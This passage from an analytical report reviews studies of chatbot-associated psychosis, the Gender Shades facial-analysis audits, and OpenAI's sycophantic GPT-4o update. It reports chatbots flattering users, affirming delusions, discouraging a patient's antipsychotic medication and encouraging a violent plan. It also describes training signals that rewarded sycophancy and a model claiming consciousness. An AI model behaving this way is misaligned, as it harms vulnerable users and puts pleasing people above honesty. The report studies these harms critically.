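Torous and two co-authors proposed asking what role the chatbot played instead of asking "Is this AI psychosis?" In their scheme, it can be a *catalyst*, which triggers psychotic symptoms in someone with no history of them, or an *amplifier*, which worsens existing symptoms. It can be a *co-author*, which develops a harmful story with the user over many exchanges and encourages risky action. Or it can be the *object* of the delusion, as when someone becomes convinced that it is conscious. Torous considers catalyst cases very rare. A person developing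 schizophrenia who thinks a chatbot has supernatural powers will probably develop the illness even without the chatbot.

### What the Danish notes contained

Østergaard and two colleagues carried out the first large search of hospital records, using data from the psychiatric service of the Central Denmark Region, which serves about 1.4 million people. The search covered 10.7 million clinical notes from the 53,974 patients who had contact with the service between 1 September 2022 and 12 June 2025. The researchers looked for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and ten variant spellings of each that ChatGPT had suggested.

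The search found 181 notes on 126 patients. According to PsyPost, two researchers read each note independently and discussed any disagreements. They judged that the notes on 38 patients were compatible with harm from a chatbot. Delusions were the most common problem (11 patients), followed by suicidality or self-harm (six) and eating disorders (five). The remaining 16 patients fell into seven categories, including mania, obsessions and anxiety. Danish privacy rules prevented the team from giving exact numbers for these categories or describing individual patients. The researchers also found 32 patients who used chatbots in seemingly constructive ways, such as for companionship or to understand their symptoms, and 20 who used them for practical tasks.

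The standard for harm was low. A note qualified if chatbot use "potentially" contributed to a patient's symptoms, as when someone with an eating disorder used ChatGPT to count calories. The researchers stressed that the notes are not evidence of a causal effect, because nobody knows how these patients would have fared without a chatbot. They also warned against treating the count as a rate of harm. Staff had not systematically asked patients about chatbots, and the search would have missed notes that mentioned only "AI" or another company's product.

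Østergaard went further in *New research*, Aarhus University's press release about the study. He called the 38 cases "the tip of the iceberg" and said that enough was now known to call chatbots risky for people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. The warning is sensible as a precaution. His suggestion that there are many more cases is plausible, but it is a guess, because the study could not measure what the notes left out.

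### Twenty-eight patients at Vanderbilt

The second study began after clinicians at Vanderbilt noticed more patients arriving with AI-related delusions, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched notes from 1 December 2022 to 15 April 2026 for words related to AI. They kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder, then read the notes to discard accidental matches.

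The researchers narrowed 215,712 patients who had received mental health care to 73, whom they sorted into three groups. In 28 cases, which they called AI psychosis, using a chatbot had worsened the patient's psychosis. Another 28 patients had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use, and 17 had used AI for neutral purposes such as looking up recipes. A definition that included every delusion about AI would have doubled the count to 56.

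| Among the 28 patients with AI psychosis | Patients | Percent |
|---|---|---|
| Amplifier: worsened existing symptoms | 18 | 64.3 |
| Object: became the focus of a delusion | 6 | 21.4 |
| Catalyst: set off new symptoms | 3 | 10.7 |
| Co-author: developed a harmful story with the user | 0 | 0 |
| None of the four | 1 | 3.6 |
| In a first psychotic episode | 17 | 60.7 |
| History of psychiatric medication | 25 | 89.3 |
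| ChatGPT named in the notes | 15 | 53.6 |
| Documented after GPT-4o's release | 24 | 85.7 |

Seventeen patients were in their first episode, but the chatbot had set off new symptoms in only three. Both can be true because psychosis often develops gradually, and someone can already have odd beliefs when they start discussing them with a chatbot. A first episode also does not mean that the person was previously well. Only three of the 28 patients had no history of psychiatric medication, so at least 14 of the 17 first-episode patients must have had one.

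Most patients with AI psychosis in the study were in their first episode. Psychiatric News' headline says something slightly different, that AI psychosis is more common in first-episode patients. To know that, we would need to know how many first-episode patients Vanderbilt treated. The headline may well be right, though. Only 18 percent of the patients with neutral AI use were in a first episode, and the two groups were about the same age, so youth doesn't explain the difference. Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, told Psychiatric News that people in the early stages are "hungry for answers" about what is happening to them. That would explain why they turn to a chatbot, and it means that the illness may lead to heavy use as well as result from it.

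The timing of the cases is weaker evidence against GPT-4o, the ChatGPT model known for flattering its users. About 57 percent of the study period came after its release in May 2024, so if cases had appeared at a steady rate, 16 of the 28 would have come after the release. In fact, 24 did, but far more people were using chatbots by then. The records of at least nine of those 24 patients didn't mention ChatGPT, let alone a particular model. Bergson and colleagues say their study design can't establish causation.

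All of these results are fragile because they come from so few patients. The raters agreed on the chatbot's role in 83 percent of cases, using categories that nobody has validated clinically. If they had classified two patients differently, the number of catalyst cases could have been as low as one or as high as five.

### Three percentages that measure different things

Dividing 28 by 215,712 gives 0.013 percent, or about one patient in 7,700. Bergson and colleagues calculate this prevalence correctly but are wrong to call it "conditional on a patient receiving a psychosis diagnosis", because a conditional figure would count only patients with that diagnosis in the denominator. Their denominator is everyone who received mental health care, including people treated for insomnia or mild anxiety. If one in 20 of those patients had a psychosis diagnosis (an invented share), the conditional figure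 would be 0.26 percent, 20 times as high.

The paper also states that its result "converges" with OpenAI's figures for possible signs of psychosis or mania, which were 0.07 percent of weekly users and 0.01 percent of messages. The message figure is close to Vanderbilt's 0.013 percent only by coincidence, because it counts messages rather than people, and OpenAI's user figure is more than five times as high as Vanderbilt's. The Danish result, 38 out of 53,974, matches the user figure at 0.07 percent, but this is also a coincidence, as the table shows.

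| | Denmark | Vanderbilt | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denominator | Psychiatric patients | All mental health patients | People using ChatGPT |
| Period | 33 months | 40 months | One week |
| What counted | Any possible harm to mental health from a chatbot | Psychosis that a chatbot worsened | Possible signs of psychosis or mania, whatever the cause |
| Source | Clinicians' notes | Clinicians' notes | Automated analysis of chats |
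| Share | 0.07% | 0.013% | 0.07% |

There is no simple way to convert OpenAI's figure into Vanderbilt's, because they count different cases in different populations. A man with long-standing bipolar disorder who writes to ChatGPT during a manic episode could be counted in OpenAI's figure even if the chatbot replies perfectly. He would be counted in Vanderbilt's only if he was a patient there, had a diagnosis of psychosis, and had a clinician who recorded that chatbot use had made it worse. Many of Vanderbilt's 215,712 patients may never have used a chatbot, whereas everyone in OpenAI's denominator had used one that week.

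### What the notes miss and what publicity adds

In the Danish study, only 126 of 53,974 patients, or 0.23 percent, had a clinical note that mentioned a chatbot. But *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* cites surveys from Germany, Britain and the United States in which roughly 25 to 50 percent of people say they use such chatbots for their mental health. As many as 77 percent of American psychologists report that their patients use AI, according to Scientific American's *1 in 3 psychologists say their patients use AI*.

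If one in ten of the Danish patients had used a chatbot, the notes would have recorded about 2 percent of the users. Harms are probably undercounted less, because a psychiatrist is more likely to write down that a patient thinks ChatGPT is God than that he asked it for a recipe. But some patients hide their chatbot use. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who had improved little after six weeks on an antipsychotic for a first episode. His parents reported that he was increasingly secretive and spent most evenings alone with an AI system. A search of his early notes might have found no mention of it. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of patients' use of language models, points out that other patients admit to using a chatbot but not what they tell it. People who never see a doctor don't appear in medical records at all.

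Publicity, in contrast, raises the count. A psychiatrist who has read about AI psychosis is more likely to ask about chatbots, and perhaps to see a chatbot's influence in an illness that would have developed anyway. Østergaard said that part of the rise in the Danish notes was probably due to greater awareness among staff. The problem should be worse at Vanderbilt, whose records run to April 2026, well after the term became widely known. This notoriety bias makes the records less reliable as evidence of a trend than as evidence that cases exist. Asking every psychiatric patient the same questions about AI would reduce both errors.

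Even with better questions, researchers would need dated conversations to tell whether the delusion or the heavy use came first. Psychiatrists at the University of California, San Francisco and scientists at Stanford have planned a study comparing patients' chat logs with their treatment records, according to UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*.

### What the press got right and wrong

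The press was right that something was happening, and it noticed before most of the profession did. Even in August 2026, *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* found only seven articles on AI psychosis, six of them conceptual and one a test with simulated users. The Danish records are the best confirmation of the early stories. They describe chatbots reinforcing delusions and end in June 2025, before the label was widespread, so clinicians were not just repeating what they had read in the newspapers.

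Reporters also identified a real fault in the product. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) draws on the transcript of a conversation between ChatGPT and a London patient in his thirties who believed his brain had been rewired and perfected. The chatbot gave him some sound advice, including to sleep and not to quit his job without a plan. But it also affirmed his "spiritual awakening", played down the possibility that he was manic, and discouraged him from taking the antipsychotic the hospital had prescribed. He refused the drug, citing the chatbot's advice.

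A news story based on that transcript could have been compelling but wrong about the cause. The man had taken a large dose of magic mushrooms, along with ketamine, cocaine and alcohol, and then slept about five hours in total over six nights. Shah and Morrin considered the drugs the more likely cause and called any contribution from the chatbot speculative. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes another early clinical case, in which a 26-year-old woman came to believe that she could communicate with her dead brother. She had no history of psychosis, but she had been taking prescription stimulants and had gone without sleep.

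More than half of the news articles in Chung and colleagues' sample didn't say whether the person had a history of mental illness. The typical press story of 2025 was about an ordinary person whom a chatbot drove mad, but that description might fit three of the 28 patients at Vanderbilt. Reporters may still have found real examples of this rarest kind of case, because a sudden breakdown in someone with no psychiatric history is more newsworthy than a relapse.

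The most violent press cases also differ from the hospital ones. Torous's example of a co-author is Jaswant Singh Chail, who broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle in 2021 intending to kill the Queen, after a chatbot had encouraged his plan. Bergson and colleagues found no co-author cases. People like Chail are more likely to appear in court records than in a search of one hospital's notes, which would also miss people who died before seeing a psychiatrist. Hospital records can therefore correct the impression that chatbots usually start the illness, but they are a poor measure of how often the worst outcomes happen.

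Some outlets continued to overstate the evidence after the clinical studies appeared. Fortune (2026) reported Østergaard as warning that chatbots are "designed to target those most vulnerable", but in his university's press release he said that they tend to validate whatever a user believes. Becker's reported OpenAI's weekly figure of 0.07 percent as a monthly one. The OECD's incident monitor logged the Danish study itself as an incident, under the title *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026). According to the entry's AI-generated summary, chatbots can worsen delusions, and according to its explanation, their use has "directly led" to worsening illness and suicides. The Danish researchers had said that their study did not establish causation, but anyone who uses that database to count AI incidents will now include it.

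## Facial-analysis audits: a measured case of publicity leading to fixes

To find out whether publicity led a company to fix its product, researchers have to test the product before and after the publicity, and preferably also test one that received none. Researchers did this with facial-analysis software in 2017 and 2018. The versions they tested are long out of date, but few later cases offer evidence as good. Hospital records, for example, can confirm that chatbots worsened some people's delusions, but they don't show whether news stories led any company to make its chatbot safer.

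### Three classifiers and 1,270 politicians

Facial *analysis* software estimates something about a person, such as their age or sex, from a photograph. Facial *recognition* software is meant to match a face to another picture of the same person. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested how often facial analysis products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which makes Face++, got a person's sex wrong.

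Existing sets of test photographs were poorly suited to this. In one US government set, only 4.4 percent of the people were darker-skinned women, so a program could fail on every one and still score above 95 percent. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Finland, Iceland and Sweden. A dermatologist assigned each person's final skin type on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, and the researchers counted the first three types as lighter and the rest as darker.

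Overall, the three products were right about 88 to 94 percent of the time. Their error rates for lighter-skinned men were 0.8 percent or less. For darker-skinned women, they were 20.8 percent (Microsoft), 34.5 percent (Face++) and 34.7 percent (IBM). The set contained about 270 darker-skinned women, so IBM's product took roughly 94 of them for men. (The paper defines its error rate differently, as the share of a product's verdicts that were wrong, but the numbers in its results only add up if they are the share of people misclassified.)

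Lower-quality photographs from the African parliaments could have produced the same pattern. To check, Buolamwini and Gebru looked at South Africa alone, where the portraits were consistent in quality and the people in them had a wide range of skin types. All of Microsoft's errors in that group were on darker-skinned women.

### A private warning before the headlines

The researchers sent the paper to the three companies on 19 December 2017, with the company names removed. This followed the computer security custom of telling the manufacturer about a flaw before telling the public. The New York Times covered the study on 9 February 2018, and Buolamwini presented it at a conference on 24 February, this time naming the companies.

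IBM released a new version 66 days after the private warning and only two weeks after the Times article, so it must have started work before the article appeared. It probably acted because it knew publicity was coming and saw a chance to have something to announce when it did. Microsoft and Face++ followed in late June, 189 and 190 days after the warning.

The Times headline was "Facial Recognition Is Accurate, if You're a White Guy", although the study had tested facial analysis, not facial recognition. Amazon later based its best argument on the difference between the two.

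### The retest

In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) ran the same photographs through the three products again on 21 August 2018. They also tested products from Amazon and Kairos, which *Gender Shades* had not named. They chose Amazon because it was promoting its Rekognition software to police. Kairos was a small firm that had responded publicly to the first study.

| Company | Named in 2018 | Error for darker-skinned women, May 2017 | Error for darker-skinned women, August 2018 | Error for lighter-skinned men, August 2018 |
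|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 0.5% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 0.3% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | 0.0% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | 0.0% |

Microsoft's product went from misclassifying about 56 darker-skinned women to about four. IBM halved its error rate but still got one in six wrong. IBM had published a much lower figure, 3.5 percent, from its own reconstruction of the test. The figures differ because IBM counted only the verdicts in which its software was at least 99 percent confident, whereas Raji and Buolamwini counted them all. Leaving out the faces a product is unsure about lowers its error rate, and readers of IBM's announcement would have had little reason to suspect that IBM had done this.

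### Did publicity cause the gains?

The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker than it looks because nobody had tested them in 2017. They may have been improving just as fast from a worse start.

But Amazon, at least, had probably not improved as much as the three companies named in the study. IBM improved least of the three, by 17.7 percentage points. If Amazon had improved by as much over the same period, its error rate in 2017 would have been about 49 percent, barely better than chance. Kairos would have started at about 40 percent, which is high but plausible.

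The companies still differed in other ways. Raji and Buolamwini didn't choose them at random, and Kairos had clearly read the first study, so the publicity had reached it to some extent. Kairos was also much smaller than Microsoft or IBM, though Amazon was not.

New training data and competition, sometimes offered as alternative explanations, are better seen as part of how the audit worked. VentureBeat reported in January 2019 that Microsoft had expanded its training data to cover both sexes and more skin tones and ages. That explains how Microsoft reduced the errors, but not why it did so that spring. The researchers named several competitors at once partly so that each would feel pressure when another improved.

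The best evidence of a causal link is that IBM and Microsoft both referred to *Gender Shades* when they announced their new versions. Face++ had the largest drop in errors but said the least about it, at least in English, so the case for crediting the audit is weakest for Face++. Buolamwini co-wrote both the audit and the retest, so she had a stake in finding that the audit had worked. Her error rates are easier to trust than her explanation for why they fell, because anyone could check the rates by running the photographs again.

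### Improving the test score or the product

A company that knows which test it will face can prepare for that test and neglect everything else. Raji and Buolamwini had not given the photographs to any company by August 2018, but the paper described them well enough for IBM to assemble a similar set.

*Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) tested Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai, which no one had publicly audited, using different photographs of 80 celebrities. It also tested other tasks, including guessing people's ages. The table gives the difference between the highest and lowest accuracy among four groups (lighter-skinned and darker-skinned men and women) in October 2019.

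| Company | Earlier public audit of gender classification | Gap in guessing sex | Gap in guessing age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 0.25 points | 29.5 points |
| Amazon | Yes | 0.50 points | 29.1 points |
| Clarifai | No | 19.1 points | 11.2 points |

The gains in gender classification therefore extended beyond the parliamentary portraits. The new photographs were hard enough to reveal a gap, since Clarifai's product had a large one. Amazon, one of the companies that had lagged, now did about as well as Microsoft.

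The age results were much worse, and darker-skinned women again fared worst. Raji and colleagues suggested that audits may give companies a reason to fix only the tasks that auditors test. That fits the results, but without age tests from before 2018 we can't tell whether this gap had changed. Guessing an age within eight years is also harder than guessing a sex, and none of the products was good at it.

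Later tests suggest that the fixes lasted, though not completely. *Beyond Skin Tone* (2023) altered the skin colour in photographs and tested newer products on them, including Amazon's and Microsoft's. Lightening someone's skin still made the software more likely to classify them as a woman. *My Kind of Woman* (2024) found that Amazon's product was highly accurate overall, but less accurate for Asian women whom the study classed as unattractive. Neither study repeated the original test, so their results aren't directly comparable with those from 2017 and 2018.

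Gender classification does well on the first three of the four questions for judging a fix: the behaviour changed, outsiders measured the change, and it lasted at least a year. However, people had been worried about the police arresting the wrong person, and few had been worried about software that guesses a politician's sex.

### Amazon disputes the results

Amazon replied the day after the second study made the news. In *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*, Matt Wood, a manager in Amazon's cloud business, AWS, called the paper and the newspaper article about it misleading.

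His first objection was that the researchers had tested facial analysis and drawn conclusions about facial recognition, a separate feature built with different data. He was right that one can't infer the error rate of facial recognition from that of facial analysis. *Note to Press* (2019), from the think tank ITIF, similarly accused virtually all the press coverage of confusing the two. But Amazon also sold facial analysis, and its customers had reason to care that the feature misclassified nearly a third of darker-skinned women.

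Wood also objected that the researchers hadn't used the recommended confidence threshold. But the 99 percent threshold he cited was the one Amazon recommended to police using facial recognition. He didn't show that customers who used the software to sort photographs by sex used a similar threshold.

His third point was that Amazon had significantly improved the product in November 2018, after the retest. The October 2019 results support this claim. They don't make the earlier figure wrong, because customers in August 2018 were using the earlier version. They also don't show that *Actionable Auditing* caused the improvement, since the update came two months before the paper was published. The American Civil Liberties Union had already tested Amazon's facial recognition by then, so the company was under public pressure from another source.

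Wood also reported that Amazon had tested more than 12,000 images of men and women from six ethnic groups and found no significant difference in accuracy between the groups. He gave no error rate for any group, and ethnicity is not the same as skin colour. Readers could not check Amazon's result, whereas the researchers had published numbers that Amazon could try to refute.

### Withdrawals, and the errors that remain

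The argument soon moved on from accuracy. *A.I. experts question Amazon's facial recognition technology* (Metz & Singer, 2019) reported that in April 2019 at least 25 prominent AI researchers, including a Turing Award winner, asked Amazon to stop selling facial recognition to police. Buolamwini had gone further in January, arguing in *Amazon should halt use of facial recognition technology for policing* (2019) that police and others could abuse such services however accurate they were. A lower error rate does not answer that objection, and could make mass surveillance more effective.

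In June 2020, during the US protests for racial equity, IBM left the facial recognition market. Amazon suspended police use of its product for at least a year, and Microsoft said it wouldn't sell to police until Congress had regulated the technology. The timing suggests that the protests were the immediate cause of these decisions, though the audits had given campaigners and legislators figures to cite. A withdrawal protects people only from that company's product, because police can buy from another supplier.

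By then, NIST, the US government's standards institute, had tested facial recognition directly. Its 2019 study of 189 algorithms found that most performed differently across demographic groups. When checking whether two photographs showed the same person, they wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces, depending on the algorithm. The newspapers had therefore been roughly right about facial recognition, although the study they relied on hadn't measured it. Some of the most accurate algorithms for searching a database had differences too small to detect, as ITIF's *The Critics Were Wrong* pointed out, but that only helps people whose police force uses one of them.

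NIST still runs the tests. Its *FRTE Demographics* page lists each algorithm's highest and lowest false match rates across groups defined by age, sex and region of birth. *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reports that gaps between groups remained in September 2026. This is despite NIST naming the products, publishing the numbers and repeating the test. A long technical table may embarrass companies less than a headline does, or false matches may be harder to fix.

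Errors also depend on how people use the software. In November 2026, inspectors of police in England and Wales reported that a system for searching stored images was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Facial Recognition Wrongful Arrest Risk, HMICFRS* (2026). Some investigators didn't know that a match was only a lead and needed further checks before an arrest.

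Publicity about a fault seems to last much longer than publicity about its repair. The 2017 figures are still cited, though the products they described no longer exist in that form. *Fairness through Feedback* (2025) cites the 34.7 percent error rate in the present tense. CaraComp's *Facial Recognition Bias* (2026), from a company that sells face-matching software, warns that a facial recognition system can be 99 percent accurate overall and still be wrong 34 percent of the time for one group. The 34 percent figure appears to come from *Gender Shades*, where it described software that guessed people's sex and was about 88 to 90 percent accurate overall.

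### Whether other public audits have worked

Reviewers keep citing *Gender Shades* as an example. *AI auditing* (2024) credits it with real improvements to products but describes the effect of many other audits as unclear. Some audits led companies or researchers to withdraw a dataset. Audits that changed nothing are less likely to become famous, so we can't infer from this one success how often the method works.

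Raji and Buolamwini could measure the repair because the first audit had attached an error rate to a named product, using photographs they could run again. Most other cases lack such a baseline. When users complained that Twitter's image previews favoured white faces, the company acknowledged the problem and committed to changing how it cropped pictures, according to *Everyday algorithm auditing* (2021), but a commitment can't be compared with an earlier score. Chatbots are even harder to retest because each answer depends on the whole conversation before it.

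The choice of measure also matters. *Certifying fairness in face recognition* (Sanon, 2026) describes research showing that no single measure can reliably assess demographic bias, so a company may improve on one measure but not another. Something similar happened after Meta agreed with the US Department of Justice in 2022 to make its delivery of housing advertisements less discriminatory. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) found that Meta's new system reduced the disparities but made each person more expensive to reach, so the same budget bought less exposure to advertisements for opportunities. The settlement permitted this because it allowed Meta to narrow the gap by showing such advertisements to fewer people overall.

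The closest thing to a repeated *Gender Shades* for today's AI developers is a yearly index that scores named companies on how much they disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the average score rose from 37 out of 100 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025. Part of the fall is probably due to changes that year in the index's questions and the addition of new companies. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle, and the researchers inferred that these companies want to avoid a bad score but gain little from a very good one. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) recommends repeated tests after a product's release and a public registry of audits, which would at least make it easier to find the audits that companies ignored.

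## The flattering GPT-4o update and the users who wanted it back

The companies that *Gender Shades* tested took months to release better software. In April 2025, OpenAI released a ChatGPT update, found that it flattered users excessively, and withdrew it, all within five days. This fault is called *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with and flatter users at the expense of accuracy or safety. In August, users complained that a new model was too cold, and OpenAI gave in even faster.

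### Five days in April

OpenAI began releasing the update to GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it was clear by Sunday that the model was misbehaving. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

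Meanwhile, users were posting screenshots. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news digest from DeepLearning.AI, called the results "laughable and sometimes worrisome". Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes the model going beyond compliments to endorse harmful and delusional statements, and OpenAI admitted that the model had fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) wrote on 30 April that several journalists had contacted him about the problem. By then OpenAI had finished rolling back the update, so users' complaints probably did more than newspapers to bring about the rollback.

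OpenAI could also act quickly because it still had the old version. Restoring an old model takes about a day, but it only helps if that model doesn't have the same fault.

### Why the usual tests looked good

In *reinforcement learning*, one part of a chatbot's training, the model writes answers to a prompt, the company scores them using several "reward signals", and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

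A hypothetical example shows how this can happen. A user asks about a poor business plan. An honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If user ratings count for 30 percent of the total, the honest answer scores higher overall, 0.71 to 0.62. If they count for 50 percent, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.70 to 0.65, and training makes the model more flattering although nobody intended it.

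OpenAI had three chances to notice the sycophancy before launch. Its automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with other people's. Those users seemed to like it. But OpenAI's A/B tests rely on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so this one largely measured whether the model pleased users, which training had just rewarded it for doing.

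The third check, by expert testers, came closest to catching the problem. Some of them said the model felt "slightly off", but OpenAI gave more weight to the good numbers and released the update. It later called this decision "the wrong call".

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said little more than that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Willison called the post "relatively thin". OpenAI published a longer and unusually frank account on 2 May, though nobody outside the company can check which change caused the sycophancy.

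In the second post, OpenAI also promised to treat behaviour problems, including personality problems, as grounds for blocking a launch even when A/B tests looked good. It said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. Most of these promises concern internal procedures, so outsiders have to judge them by the models released afterwards. Neither post included a sycophancy score for the withdrawn version or the restored one.

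### The August protest

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Willison noted that the older models disappeared from each account when it received GPT-5, with no transition period. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes in which a user said that GPT-4o had helped with anxiety and depression and had a warmth that "felt... human".

Sam Altman gave in within a day and promised to bring GPT-4o back. Platformer dates the promise to Sunday 10 August, but Willison had already recorded it on Friday 8 August. At first it covered only subscribers to the $20-a-month Plus plan. On 12 August GPT-4o returned by default for all paying customers, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*.

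Some users protested for reasons other than wanting to be flattered. The system that chose which version of GPT-5 should answer broke down for part of the first day, and Altman said this made the model seem "way dumber". Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, traced much of the anger to that system. Some subscribers had also built their work around the old models. The protest doesn't show how many people missed GPT-4o's sycophancy and how many missed a familiar tool.

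Still, users had now pushed OpenAI towards a more agreeable chatbot twice, first through their ratings and then through their complaints. ITPro's *OpenAI thought it hit a home run with GPT-5* reported that Altman said the company would make GPT-5 "warmer". In October he announced a version of ChatGPT whose behaviour would be closer to what people had liked about GPT-4o. He said the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of concern for mental health and could now relax the restrictions in most cases.

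It is hard for safety complaints to create as much commercial pressure as subscribers who want a model back. A subscriber who misses GPT-4o knows what they have lost and can cancel, but someone whose delusion the model supports may like it and give it a thumbs-up. The people with the most reason to complain may therefore be giving it the highest ratings.

### Retirement

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, and *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms that it did. That gave users fifteen days, a short time to describe as "plenty of notice". The company said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and that it had used the feedback from August to improve the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

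The 0.1 percent figure may understate GPT-4o's popularity, because since August only paying customers had been able to choose it, and most users don't pay. If, hypothetically, 5 percent of users paid, 0.1 percent of all users would be 2 percent of those who could choose it. Given ChatGPT's size, 0.1 percent was also probably hundreds of thousands of people.

Some users took the retirement badly. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, described people trying to recreate the model. OpenAI kept GPT-4o available through its API, which software developers use to build their own products, but this time it didn't reverse its decision. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) had predicted that the model was leaving "likely for good".

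### Whether later models do better

Outside researchers have compared GPT-4o with its successors using several methods, and all found that the later models supported delusions less. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), an early test with simulated users, gave GPT-4o an average score of 1.08 for confirming delusions and GPT-5 a score of 0.42. In the same test, GPT-5 made an average of 3.75 safety interventions per scenario, compared with 1.75 for GPT-4o.

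*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT in the public app as well as through the API. Another AI model played a trusting user who was interested in conspiracies, showed signs of mania or had a pet theory, and each of the 56 conversations ran for 20 turns. Two research assistants marked every instance of eight behaviours and rated its strength from 1 to 3. The table gives average totals per reply for five of the behaviours.

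| | GPT-4o, app | GPT-5, app | GPT-4o, API | GPT-5, API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcing delusions | 3.57 | 1.06 | 6.59 | 1.02 |
| Escalating the drama | 1.73 | 0.28 | 3.01 | 0.11 |
| Sycophancy | 1.66 | 0.78 | 1.98 | 0.77 |
| Pushing back | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.63 |
| Suggesting outside help | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.02 | 1.50 |

In the app, GPT-5 reinforced delusions much less than GPT-4o did, but it pushed back barely more often. Kirgis and colleagues say GPT-5 averaged nearly one sycophantic act per reply, which is slightly too harsh. Each act scores at least 1, so its average score of 0.78 means at most about four acts in every five replies. The two assistants also agreed poorly about what counted as sycophancy, so the figures for delusions are more reliable.

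GPT-4o did far worse through the API than in the app. One possible reason is that GPT-5 wrote some of the app replies credited to GPT-4o. OpenAI had said it might pass sensitive conversations to GPT-5.

GPT-5 also changed without getting a new name. By these measures, it produced about ten times as much bad behaviour as good through the API in mid-August 2025. By early October, it produced more good than bad, so a test of "GPT-5" could be out of date within two months. The parents of Adam Raine sued OpenAI between those dates, and legal pressure could have contributed to the change, but so could work that had begun earlier.

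### What happens in long conversations

Twenty turns is short compared with the conversations in reported cases of AI-associated delusions, so *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) gave five models the history of a much longer one. A researcher had produced it in September 2025 by talking to GPT-5 as Lee, a depressed and isolated man who came to believe that reality was a computer simulation. By the end of the 116 turns, GPT-5 had taken a name and claimed to be conscious, which is further evidence that the early GPT-5 still had the problem.

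The researchers then sent each model another message from Lee, such as one saying he planned to stop his psychiatric medication or withdraw from his family. They did this with none of the earlier conversation, with its first 50 turns and with all 116. Raters who didn't know which model had written a reply scored it from 0 to 3 for risky behaviour, such as accepting a delusion as true, and for safe behaviour, such as suggesting outside help.

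GPT-4o averaged 1.51 for risk and 0.37 for safety. GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, averaged 0.12 and 2.35. The history raised GPT-4o's risk score from 0.77 to 2.12 but made GPT-5.2 safer. When Lee asked for a letter telling his family about the simulation, GPT-5.2 declined and instead drafted one saying he was struggling and needed support.

Nicholls and colleagues tested the original GPT-4o from May 2024, not the version OpenAI withdrew, so their results can't show how bad the April update was. But they do show that the model could reinforce delusions long before that update, which means returning to an earlier version was unlikely to fix the problem. The study used only one invented patient and, with few exceptions, one reply per message, but the gap between the two models was very large.

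Google's Gemini 3 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast scored 1.60 and 1.91 for risk, no better than the older GPT-4o, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.26. All three newer models date from November 2025. The results suggest that GPT-5.2's improvement came from OpenAI's choices, not just from general progress in AI. Publicity may have influenced those choices, since OpenAI had received most of the bad press about delusions, but Anthropic achieved a similar result with much less of it. Claude was also the warmest of the five models when it had the full history, so a safe chatbot can also be warm.

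### Real conversations, replayed

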